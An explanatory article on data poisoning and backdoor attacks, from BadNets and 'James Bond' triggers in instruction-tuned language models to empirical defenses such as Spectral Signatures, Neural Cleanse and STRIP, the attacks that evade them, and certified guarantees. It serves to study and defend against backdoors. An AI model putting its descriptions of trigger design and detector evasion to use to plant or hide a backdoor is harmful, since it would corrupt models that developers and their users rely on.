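# Why empirical defenses against data poisoning and backdoors give no guarantees, and what certified defenses offer instead

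## What are poisoning and backdoor attacks, and what would a guarantee against them say?

A machine learning model gets its behavior from training data, a collection of examples that a training algorithm uses to set the model's internal numbers, or parameters. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "dog", and the trained model, called a classifier, assigns labels to new inputs. Developers usually gather some of these examples from the web, users or public collections, which gives whoever supplies them some influence over the model. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters, adds or removes training examples to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants during or after training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other feature the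 attacker chooses.

Suppose an attacker pastes a small white square into the corner of some training photographs of cats, cars and trees, and labels all of them "dog". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and for these photographs the square is the only reliable clue. The model then classifies ordinary pictures as well as before, but labels any picture with the square "dog". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced this kind of backdoor, demonstrated a similar attack on traffic signs. The researchers trained a sign detector on American road images in which some stop signs had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labeled "speed limit". The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. When the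 researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who tested this detector on held-back clean images would have found nothing wrong, because none of them contains the square.

Poisoning also works on models that process text. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the phrase "James Bond" a trigger in language models they were training to follow instructions. They put poisoned examples into five of ten training datasets, all of them about judging sentiment or detecting abuse. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen datasets not used in training. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all of these texts as positive or harmless, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.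 The poisoned examples don't even need to contain the trigger. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a sentiment classifier frequently label inputs about James Bond as positive, using poisoned examples that never mention the name. Searching the training data for the phrase would have found none of them.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

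An untargeted poisoning attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) raised the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean ones, an addition of 3%. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks particular inputs in advance, such as one malicious program that a virus scanner should let through, and tries not to affect how the model handles anything else. A backdoor attacker doesn't have to pick the inputs in advance but must be able to put the trigger into them later. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists backdoor attacks as needing control over both training data and test data. Untargeted attacks usually show up in routine accuracy figures, as NIST points out, but a competent backdoor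 doesn't change them.

Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples look mislabeled. The white-square attack above is dirty-label poison because it uses photographs of cats visibly mislabeled "dog". In a clean-label attack, every altered example still appears correctly labeled. For the James Bond trigger, a hostile review of a Bond film labeled "positive" would be dirty-label poison, and a warm review with the same label would be clean-label poison. The warm review is weaker evidence for the false rule, but it passes inspection by a human annotator and still works if the developer relabels the data. Clean-label attacks are also possible when attackers have no control over the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a shared service but antivirus software assigns the label.

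Researchers describe these details in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and what the defender can see and control. Threat models in this field vary widely. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm is the attacker, and it may change the data, the training settings or the parameters themselves. The attacker in Wan and colleagues can only add some examples to a much larger pool and never sees the victim's parameters (a "black-box" attack). Steinhardt and colleagues let their attacker know all the clean data and the defender's whole algorithm (a "white-box" attack), but allowed it only to add examples, not to modify existing ones. They assumed this much knowledge because of an old principle in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on secrecy. The assumption is also useful in a proof,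 because a guarantee against a fully informed attacker also covers one who knows less but has the same powers.

In the threat model, what a defender knows and can do depends largely on when the defender acts. Before training, a defender has the data and can filter it. During training, the defender also controls the training procedure and can alter it. After training, the defender may have only a finished model to examine or repair, usually using a small set of examples known to be clean. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences and found that nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and 33% during it. Defenses that act only before training are rare. Most published work therefore addresses the defender with the fewest options, who cannot rerun the training and has to presume that the attack has already succeeded.

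Nearly every evaluation uses three quantities. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behavior, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. It should exclude inputs that would have produced the intended output without the trigger, because a photograph of a dog classified as "dog" is no evidence of a backdoor. Wan and colleagues, for example, inserted their phrase only into negative texts. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The poisoning budget is the largest number or share of training examples that the attacker is assumed to change. Unlike the other two quantities, it can't be measured from a dataset whose poisoned examples are unknown, so it has to be assumed.

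### Every dataset within the budget

The budget makes it possible to describe all of an attacker's options at once. Write D for the clean training set and D′ for the set on which the developer actually trains. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the options of an attacker with budget r as

B(D, r) = { D′ : max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′| ≤ r },

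where |D| is the number of examples in D, and D ∩ D′ contains the examples that the two sets share. The expression on the left of the inequality is the smallest number of modifications, deletions and insertions that turns D into D′. If D has five examples and the attacker relabels one, both sets have five members and share four, so the distance is 1. Inserting a sixth example gives 6 − 5, again 1.

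*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) instead uses the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two sets. Replacing an example counts as two changes, one for the removal and one for the addition. A budget of 10 therefore permits ten replacements under the first definition but only five under this one, and a reader who compares published figures without checking which definition each uses can be wrong by a factor of two.

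Some threat models shrink the set further. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can shift each chosen example only by a limited amount from attackers who can replace it with anything in the permitted range. But the definition of B(D, r) doesn't depend on triggers, targets or techniques, so the set includes any attack that stays within the budget, even one that hasn't been invented yet.

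The set is also very large, even in toy problems. With 100 training examples and two possible labels, an attacker who can only flip labels, and at most five of them, has about 79 million options, including flipping none. If the attacker can also edit the inputs, the number has no useful limit.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Let e(D′) be the test error of the model the developer gets by training on D′ with the defense in place. The defender wants to know the worst case, which is the largest value of e(D′) over all D′ in B(D, r). There are two ways to bound this value, one from below and one from above.

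An empirical defense is one whose support is its measured performance against a finite set of attacks. Each attack, when a researcher runs it, produces one dataset D′ and hence one value of e. The largest of a few values cannot exceed the largest of all of them, so the measurement is a lower bound on the worst case. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change a given result. Where the result is the error rate, the proof establishes a number that e(D′) does not exceed for any D′ in the set, and this is an upper bound. Together:

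largest error measured ≤ worst case ≤ certified bound.

Suppose a researcher tests a defense on the toy problem against 20 known attacks. The error is 5% without poison and 6% under the most damaging of the 20 attacks. The worst-case error is therefore at least 6%, but the experiment does not show that it is below 10%, or even below 90%, because the researcher did not measure the error on the other 79 million datasets.

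Twenty failed attacks don't show that every attack in the set would fail. If the researcher had drawn the twenty datasets at random, their failure would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of the datasets in the set do serious damage. But 14% of 79 million is 11 million, and an attacker needs only one. Known attacks also aren't a random sample. People designed them to do harm, so they are a better test than random datasets, but how much better depends on how close they come to the most damaging attack possible, which is unknown. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that, given the "near-limitless space of possible attacks", success against a known set of them cannot show that a new one will fail. Most current defenses have only this kind of support. NIST describes many advances in the field as empirical, adopted "because they appear to work in practice".

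Steinhardt and colleagues also obtained both bounds for linear classifiers on two image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. Their defense discards training examples that lie too far from the center of their class, and the attacker could add 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Two standard attacks did less damage than one the researchers derived from their own bound, so testing with the standard attacks alone would have made the defense look stronger than it was. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on either task, and the certified bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals, so the worst case is known to within a few percentage points.

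The bounds are approximate, however, because they assume that training and test error are close and that the filter does little harm to the clean data. The filter was also idealized, in that it knew the true class centers. When it instead had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, as a real defender would, an attack of the same size raised the error on the digits to 40%. This does not contradict the 7% bound, which was for the idealized filter.

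Researchers can close the gap between attacks and certificates only in very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues wrote the poisoning, training and testing of a linear model as a single optimization problem, in which every feasible solution is a working attack and every bound the solver proves is a certificate. On a synthetic dataset of 100 training points, the strongest attack matched the certified bound within the one-hour limit for budgets below six flipped labels. For six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid upper bound but could not show that it was the true worst case.

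One successful attack refutes a claim of safety, but the lack of a certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. A certificate can also be correct but useless, such as a bound that the error rate is at most 100%. On the small problems that Sosnin and colleagues studied, earlier certification methods gave this bound, a guaranteed accuracy of 0%, although the true worst case was much milder.

### The form of a guarantee

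*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the general pattern: for every dataset that the threat model permits, the model trained on it has property P. A guarantee therefore always has the form "no attack of this kind, up to this size, changes this result". A claim that omits the kind of attack, its maximum size or the protected result, such as "robust to poisoning", is not a guarantee.

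For a classifier, the guaranteed result is usually a single prediction. Jia and colleagues train many models on random samples of the data, combine their predictions by vote, and prove that the resulting label h for an input x satisfies h(D′, x) = h(D, x) for every D′ in B(D, r*). The number r* is the certified radius, the largest poisoning budget for which the prediction is proved unchanged, and it varies from one input to the next. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given budget. For handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues reached 91.1% at a budget of 100 examples. The remaining 8.9% of test images are misclassified or not certified at that budget, and an attacker may or may not be able to change the predictions for these images.

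A developer can compute the certificate on the data actually received, even though the guarantee is defined from the clean dataset, which a real defender does not have. This works because distance is symmetric, so if D′ lies within r changes of D, then D lies within r changes of D′. If the certificate's radius is at least r and the attacker made no more than r changes, the prediction is the one that clean data would have produced. Ghitu and Wicker stress that certificates based on such votes do not require clean training data. The bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues do require it, and Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using them to assess a defense at the design stage rather than to certify a deployed model.

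A backdoor attacker acts twice, first by poisoning the training data and later by adding the trigger to the input. A certificate for the prediction on a clean photograph does not extend to the same photograph with a white square in the corner, because that is a different input x. The defender has to either compute a new certificate when the altered photograph arrives or prove a stronger guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues describe such a guarantee, which covers attacks that change the test input as well as the training data.

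For generated text, it is less obvious which result should stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties. A generation is stable at budget k if no permitted change of up to k training examples alters any of its tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. It is valid if no such change can make the model produce an output from a specified harmful set. A laboratory protocol needs stability, since writing 2.2 grams instead of 2.3 may ruin the experiment. Stability is stricter than necessary for kitchen-cleaning advice, because it doesn't matter whether the answer opens with "You" or "To" as long as it never recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Validity can often be proved at larger budgets than stability, because forcing one particular output takes more votes than changing the current one, but the proof covers only the harmful outputs in the specified set.

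## What does each kind of empirical defense assume?

An empirical defense depends on an observable difference between poisoned and clean data, or between a backdoored model and an ordinary one. Researchers usually find the difference by studying a few known attacks, then build a filter, a test or a repair around it. The defense can work against any attack that produces this difference, but the set B(D, r) also contains attacks that don't. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an odd training example may be either poisoned or clean. Defenses differ in what they assume and in what a defender needs to use them.

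The main methods below date from 2018 to 2022, and several of their ideas reappear in papers from 2025 and 2026. The inventors of these methods tested them mostly on small image classifiers. Three public image datasets come up repeatedly: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as "bird" and "truck") and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes).

### Outliers among representations

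A neural network processes an input in layers of simple units called neurons. The outputs of one layer's neurons, called activations, form a list of numbers, which is the layer's representation of the input. In later layers, inputs with similar features tend to have similar representations. In the white-square attack, the network outputs "dog" for a real dog because of its ears and fur, but for a mislabeled photograph of a cat because of the square. The two photographs may therefore have different representations even though they share a label.

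Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this difference to clean a training set. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data and then, for each label, takes four steps:

1. Compute the representation R(x) of every training example x with that label, and subtract the average representation R̄, so that the points are centered on zero.
2. Find the direction v along which the centered points vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the points as its rows.
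3. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
4. Discard the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data. They don't need clean data, but they must guess the poisoning budget in step 4.

The method works when the poison stretches the cloud of points more than ordinary variety does. Suppose that 5% of the examples with the label "dog" are poison, and that the trigger shifts their representations by a distance d along one direction. Within each group, the variance along this direction (the average squared distance from the group's mean) is 1. For the two groups together it is

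1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × d² = 1 + 0.0475d².

Suppose also that dogs vary in some unrelated way, such as breed, with variance 1.5 in that direction. At d = 6, the variance in the poison direction is 2.71, which is larger, so v points along the shift. Poisoned examples then have an average score of about 33.5 and clean ones about 1.1, so the filter removes nearly all the poison. At d = 1, the variance in the poison direction is only 1.05, so v points along the breed direction instead. The filter then discards dogs of the most unusual breeds and removes, on average, only 7.5% of the poison.

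In this example, the poison direction dominates once d exceeds about 3.2. That threshold depends on the amount of poison. If only 1% of the examples are poison, the factor 0.0475 falls to 0.0099, and even a shift of 6 gives a variance of 1.36, which is too small to stand out.

Tran and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction and a share ε of the examples is poison, the top direction separates the groups whenever the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. For the numbers above, this condition requires a shift of 13.4, which is stricter than necessary, since the filter already works well at 6. The theorem applies only when the groups are far apart, and it does not show that an attack has to push them apart.

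The evidence that attacks do so comes from experiments. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled images with a small mark to the 5,000 genuine images of a class. In one of the harder runs, the backdoor initially worked on 74% of triggered images, and the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned examples. After filtering and retraining, the rate was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. In most other runs, the filter missed ten or fewer. The same computation failed on raw pixels because the signal was too weak before training amplified it. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one "pet" class to increase the natural variety, and in the runs they report, the filter still found every poisoned car labeled "pet".

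Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for two groups instead of one direction. They take the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with a given label, compress them to a few dimensions and divide them into two clusters with a standard algorithm, k-means. Since k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, the defender needs a further test, and the researchers offer three:

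- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, so a cluster that is much smaller than the other is suspect.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. Above a threshold of about 0.10 to 0.15, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If most of the examples get one particular label other than their own, such as "stop sign" for images with the label "speed limit", they are probably poison.

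In experiments on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means almost always put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones.

Researchers still build on the spectral method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process code, where the attacks succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for unlearning backdoors, flags examples with unusually large projections onto the top singular vector.

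All of these methods assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in the model's representations. Triggers that cover the whole image can violate this assumption. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering against six attacks on CIFAR-10. Both methods detected two attacks well and did poorly on the other four, which all used complex triggers covering the whole image. Very small triggers can also be a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, but Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel triggers on the same dataset, so separation does not depend on the trigger alone. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes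 an extreme case, in which patterns act as triggers in models nobody had attacked. Sets containing images with these patterns had silhouette scores no higher than those of clean sets.

### Searching for the trigger

A customer who receives a finished model from an outside firm usually has no poisoned data to filter. The customer can instead search for an input pattern that would act as a trigger, an approach called trigger inversion. An early version dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, framed the search as an optimization problem. They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the color of every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the pattern covers the original image x. The stamped image is

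x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, pixel by pixel.

For each label t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, and ℓ is small when the model outputs t. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, which for an all-or-nothing mask is simply the number of covered pixels. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors small triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the stamp still sends more than 99% of the images to t.

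Making a clean model label every picture "dog" takes a large change to the pictures. In a model with the white-square backdoor, adding the square is enough, so the norm for "dog" should be unusually small. To decide what counts as unusual, Wang and colleagues compute the median of the norms for all labels and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the norms from that median. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the norms follow a bell curve. They treat a label as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2. If the median norm is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a label with a norm of 40 has an index of 60/14.8, or about 4, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

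All six backdoored models in the main tests had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. For a 16-pixel white square on handwritten digits, the search recovered a similar shape in the same place with a norm of 12. To repair the models, Wang and colleagues trained each one for one more pass on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of them and keeping the correct labels. The attack success rate fell below 7% in all six. The method also flagged some innocent labels, including 23 in a model that recognizes 1,283 faces. Checking that model fully took about five hours on one graphics processor, because the defender has to repeat the search for every label.

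Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on images of every class, and that most labels are uninfected. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on traffic signs, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the infected label's trigger norm no longer stood out from those of clean labels. The test also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because infected labels were no longer rare. Detecting backdoors that work only on some classes requires a separate search for each pair of original and target labels, which multiplies the computation.

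A trigger can also be a change of image style, which alters each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can describe it (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*). Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, built a backdoor that activates only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. Even when they gave Neural Cleanse the attack's target label, the backdoor still worked on 99.8% of triggered images after the repair.

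### Examples the model learns first

A defender who controls training can watch how the model learns. Training makes many passes over the data, called epochs. These reduce each example's loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and the loss on poisoned examples always fell faster than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. A simple rule such as "white square means dog" takes less training to learn than the many features that distinguish real dogs.

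Removing the examples with the lowest loss early in training isn't enough, because some poisoned examples still have a high loss at that point, and a few dozen can produce a strong attack. Li and colleagues therefore designed a two-stage procedure called Anti-Backdoor Learning.

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they replace the ordinary loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

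Training reduces an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but pushes it back up once it drops below. This keeps the loss on most clean examples near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that it still ends up lower. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, training lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on that 1%, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and its label. The 1% doesn't have to include all the poison, because the remaining poisoned examples contain the same trigger. Even when half the training data was poisoned, this procedure reduced the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 100% to 5%.

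Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. Average clean accuracy was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defense but about four percentage points lower than that of a model trained normally on clean data.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same observation but adds a small side branch that connects the input directly to the network's final classifier. Early in training, the branch learns the trigger more readily than the deep main network, and additional loss terms push the two to learn different things. After training, the defender deletes the branch and the backdoor with it. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, this requires control of training but no clean data. Zhu and colleagues note that with complex triggers, the branch may fail to learn the backdoor in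 the early epochs, so the main network learns it instead. They added some of the loss terms to prevent this.

These defenses assume that the model learns poison earlier than clean data. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack or requires more poison. That is plausible, but the evidence is a pattern across nine attacks, two of which already slowed the learning of the poison somewhat. A trigger that resembles natural image content is more likely to break the assumption. One of the attacks blends a second picture faintly into the whole image, and on traffic signs it still succeeded 25% of the time after the defense. Li and colleagues suspect that the poison is harder to isolate in this case because clean images contain similar patterns.

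Isolating a fixed 1% of the training data is also a problem when the attacker poisons very few images. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images. If the attacker poisons only 50, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and the second stage trains the model to get them wrong.

### Blending the input with other images

The defender can also check each input as it arrives, once the model is in use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) makes N copies of the input, blends each with a different clean image and runs the model on all of them. A cat photograph blended with a truck should leave the model uncertain. If the cat photograph contains the white square, and the square survives the blending, the model should output "dog" with near certainty every time.

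Gao and colleagues measure the uncertainty with Shannon entropy. If yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i for the n-th blend, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

A blend contributes 0 if the model puts all its probability on one label and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two. The defender rejects inputs that score below a threshold, which is set so that only a tolerable share of clean inputs, such as 1%, falls below it. The check needs some clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights or the training data. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

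With the threshold at 1%, the test caught every triggered photograph and traffic sign in the main experiments, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with a square trigger. Digits may be harder because of how the score is calculated. It measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, so a clean input also gets a low score if the model gives its blends different labels, each with high confidence. Clean digits had an average score of only about 0.2, compared with about 1 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, which leaves a smaller gap between clean and triggered inputs.

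STRIP assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the input, no matter what the defender blends into it. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the test beyond images but relies on the same assumption. The assumption fails when a backdoor's effect depends on the rest of the input. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse" 98% of the time, but it worked on only 12% to 20% of trucks and ships. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such backdoors unless the defender has triggered examples to compare with.

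Veldanda and Garg tested a backdoor that makes a model label each digit as the next one, so the output depends on the original digit as well as the trigger. With the threshold set to reject 3% of clean inputs, STRIP let through 99.2% of the triggered ones. It also let through every traffic sign with a Post-it note trigger, even though that backdoor had a single target label. Besides a single target label, STRIP therefore requires a trigger that remains effective after blending and a model that is uncertain about blends of clean images.

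### Repair with clean data

Some defenders skip detection and try to remove any backdoor the model might have. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on Gu and colleagues' observation that backdoored inputs activate neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs. The defender measures the average activation of each neuron in a late layer on clean data, then deletes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean data falls by more than a set amount, such as four percentage points. The defender then fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on clean data.

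Liu and colleagues combine pruning with fine-tuning because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Fine-tuning adjusts only the weights of neurons that the training inputs activate, so it leaves the backdoor neurons unchanged if clean data never activates them. Pruning deletes those neurons. On a speech recognizer with a noise trigger, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced it to 2%. The combination reduced the rate from 100% to 0% for a face recognizer, but only from 99% to 29% for traffic signs, although any wrong label counted as a success for that attacker. The repair took minutes, whereas training a large model from scratch can take days.

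In Neural Attention Distillation, another repair method, from 2021, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data and uses it as a teacher. The original model then trains on clean data to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer's activations are strongest. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ten attacks succeeded an average of 20% of the time after distillation, compared with 75% after fine-pruning. But an attack that makes poisoned images resemble the target class in the model's representations still succeeded 59% of the time after distillation.

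Repair methods assume that training on clean data can change the parts of the model that contain the backdoor, once any inactive neurons have been removed. It may not, because clean examples don't contain the trigger, and a model with the backdoor can have the same loss on them as a model without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong guarantee against an attacker who supplies parameters that fine-tuning turns into another backdoored model. In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. After fine-tuning on clean images, attack success rates were still 93% to 96% in four models with backdoors from poisoned training data. Fine-tuning reduced the rates to 11% and 0% in two models whose triggers the attacker had designed to excite particular neurons.

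Fine-pruning also assumes that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean data. An attacker who knows about the defense can make clean data activate them, but the assumption can fail even without such an attacker. Veldanda and Garg repeated the sunglasses attack on face recognition from the fine-pruning experiments, changing training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and found models in which clean faces activated the backdoor neurons too. In their comparison of defenses, a sunglasses backdoor still worked 96% of the time after fine-pruning.

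### Data that does not help other data

The training-data methods described so far all look for a particular sign of poison, such as an outlying representation or a fast-falling loss. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) uses a more general property. Learning to recognize real dogs does not help a model learn that a white square means "dog", and vice versa.

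To make this precise, take a set of examples S, train a model on a random fraction α of it, and measure the error on all of S. Write ε(S) for the expected error. Now add another set T to the pool, draw the random fraction from S and T together, and again measure the error on S alone. Write this error as ε(S | T). T is incompatible with S if

ε(S) ≤ ε(S | T),

that is, if adding T does not improve performance on S. Jin and colleagues prove that if a dataset consists of two parts, and every subset of each part is incompatible with every subset of the other, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible value of ε lies entirely within one part. A defender who could find such subsets and remove them one after another would split the data into groups that are each all clean or all poison.

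Finding them exactly would take far too much computation, so the defender uses an approximation:

1. Train a model on a random sample of the data.
2. Keep the examples with the lowest loss, draw the next sample from these, and continue training.
3. Repeat with a smaller share each time, until only a small group remains.
4. Set this group aside and start again on the rest of the data.

Once all the data is in groups, the defender trains one model on each group. Each model then votes on every group, with a weight equal to the size of the group it was trained on. A model votes in favor of a group if it classifies more than half of that group's examples correctly. Groups that receive a weighted majority of favorable votes count as clean. This procedure assumes that most of the data is clean, so the threat model limits the attacker to less than half of the examples.

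On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the defense pushed the attack success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Clean accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on GTSRB. Against a standard dirty-label attack, the defense succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, while the best of three earlier defenses succeeded in 5.

The proof does not make this a certified defense, because it covers only the exact search on data that really is incompatible. For the approximate algorithm, Jin and colleagues prove only that it settles at a local optimum of a related objective, and only when α = 1. The model then trains on the whole set, which they note a deep network could memorize. They also construct a backdoor against linear classifiers that is provably incompatible with the clean data, but this does not show that other backdoors must be incompatible too.

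Poison that teaches the model something useful would violate the assumption. For example, a warm James Bond review used as clean-label poison contains ordinary praise as well as the trigger. Training on such reviews should make a model better at recognizing other positive reviews, so the poison is compatible with at least part of the clean data. Jin and colleagues tested a clean-label attack, but its images contained adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead a classifier. Success against that attack is therefore weak evidence that the defense would work against clean-label poison that keeps its useful content.

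### Assumptions and requirements compared

In the table, "control of training" means that the defender can run or rerun the full training process, not just fine-tune a finished model.

| Method | Main assumption | Clean data | Model weights | Control of training | Violating case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Poison shifts representations more than clean examples vary | No, but needs a limit on the amount of poison | Yes | Yes | Small shifts; complex triggers that cover the whole image |
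| Activation Clustering | Poison forms a separate, smaller cluster within its class | No, though it helps to set the threshold | Yes | Yes, to retrain | Complex triggers that cover the whole image |
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on every class, and few labels are infected | Yes | Yes | No | Large triggers; changes of style; a trigger that combines two objects |
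| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The model learns poison before clean data | No | Yes | Yes | Triggers that resemble natural image content |
| STRIP | The trigger determines the output even after blending | Yes | No, only output probabilities | No | Backdoors whose effect depends on the original class |
| Fine-pruning | Backdoor neurons are inactive on clean data, or fine-tuning changes them | Yes | Yes | No | Backdoors that share neurons with clean inputs and survive fine-tuning |
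| Neural Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning on clean data produces a teacher with a weaker backdoor | Yes | Yes | No | Poison that resembles the target class in the model's representations |
| Incompatibility clustering | Poison and clean data do not help the model learn each other, and most data is clean | No | Yes | Yes | Clean-label poison with useful content |

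## Can a defense work without assuming anything about the attack or the data?

No method can detect every possible backdoor without some assumption about the attack or the data, because a trigger can be identical to something that occurs naturally. Several researchers have proved limits of this kind, each for a particular attacker and defender. Their proofs also indicate which assumptions would make a defense possible.

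### Triggers that are natural features

Outlier filters such as Spectral Signatures borrow from robust statistics, where most of the data comes from a known distribution, such as a bell curve, and corrupted points stand out because they don't fit it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a comparable mathematical description of photographs. Without one, a defender has no general basis for deciding that a pattern in some photographs is artificial.

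Researchers planted a backdoor in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using hats as the trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the label "cat". In models trained on these images, adding a hat to a photograph of something else pushed the prediction toward "cat". A training set full of cats in hats could also arise innocently, for example if many of the photographs came from a website that sells pet costumes. An algorithm given only the training set must return the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or rejects honest data. A defender might catch these particular hats by looking for traces of pasting, but that would require an assumption about the attacker's tools.

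Some triggers work without any poisoning. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary model output that label. On CIFAR-10, deer antlers make models more likely to output "deer". These models have learned something reasonable, since a tennis ball is good evidence for its label, but a search for triggers could find the ball just as it would find a white square. Natural vulnerabilities like these also caused false alarms in TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoor detection.

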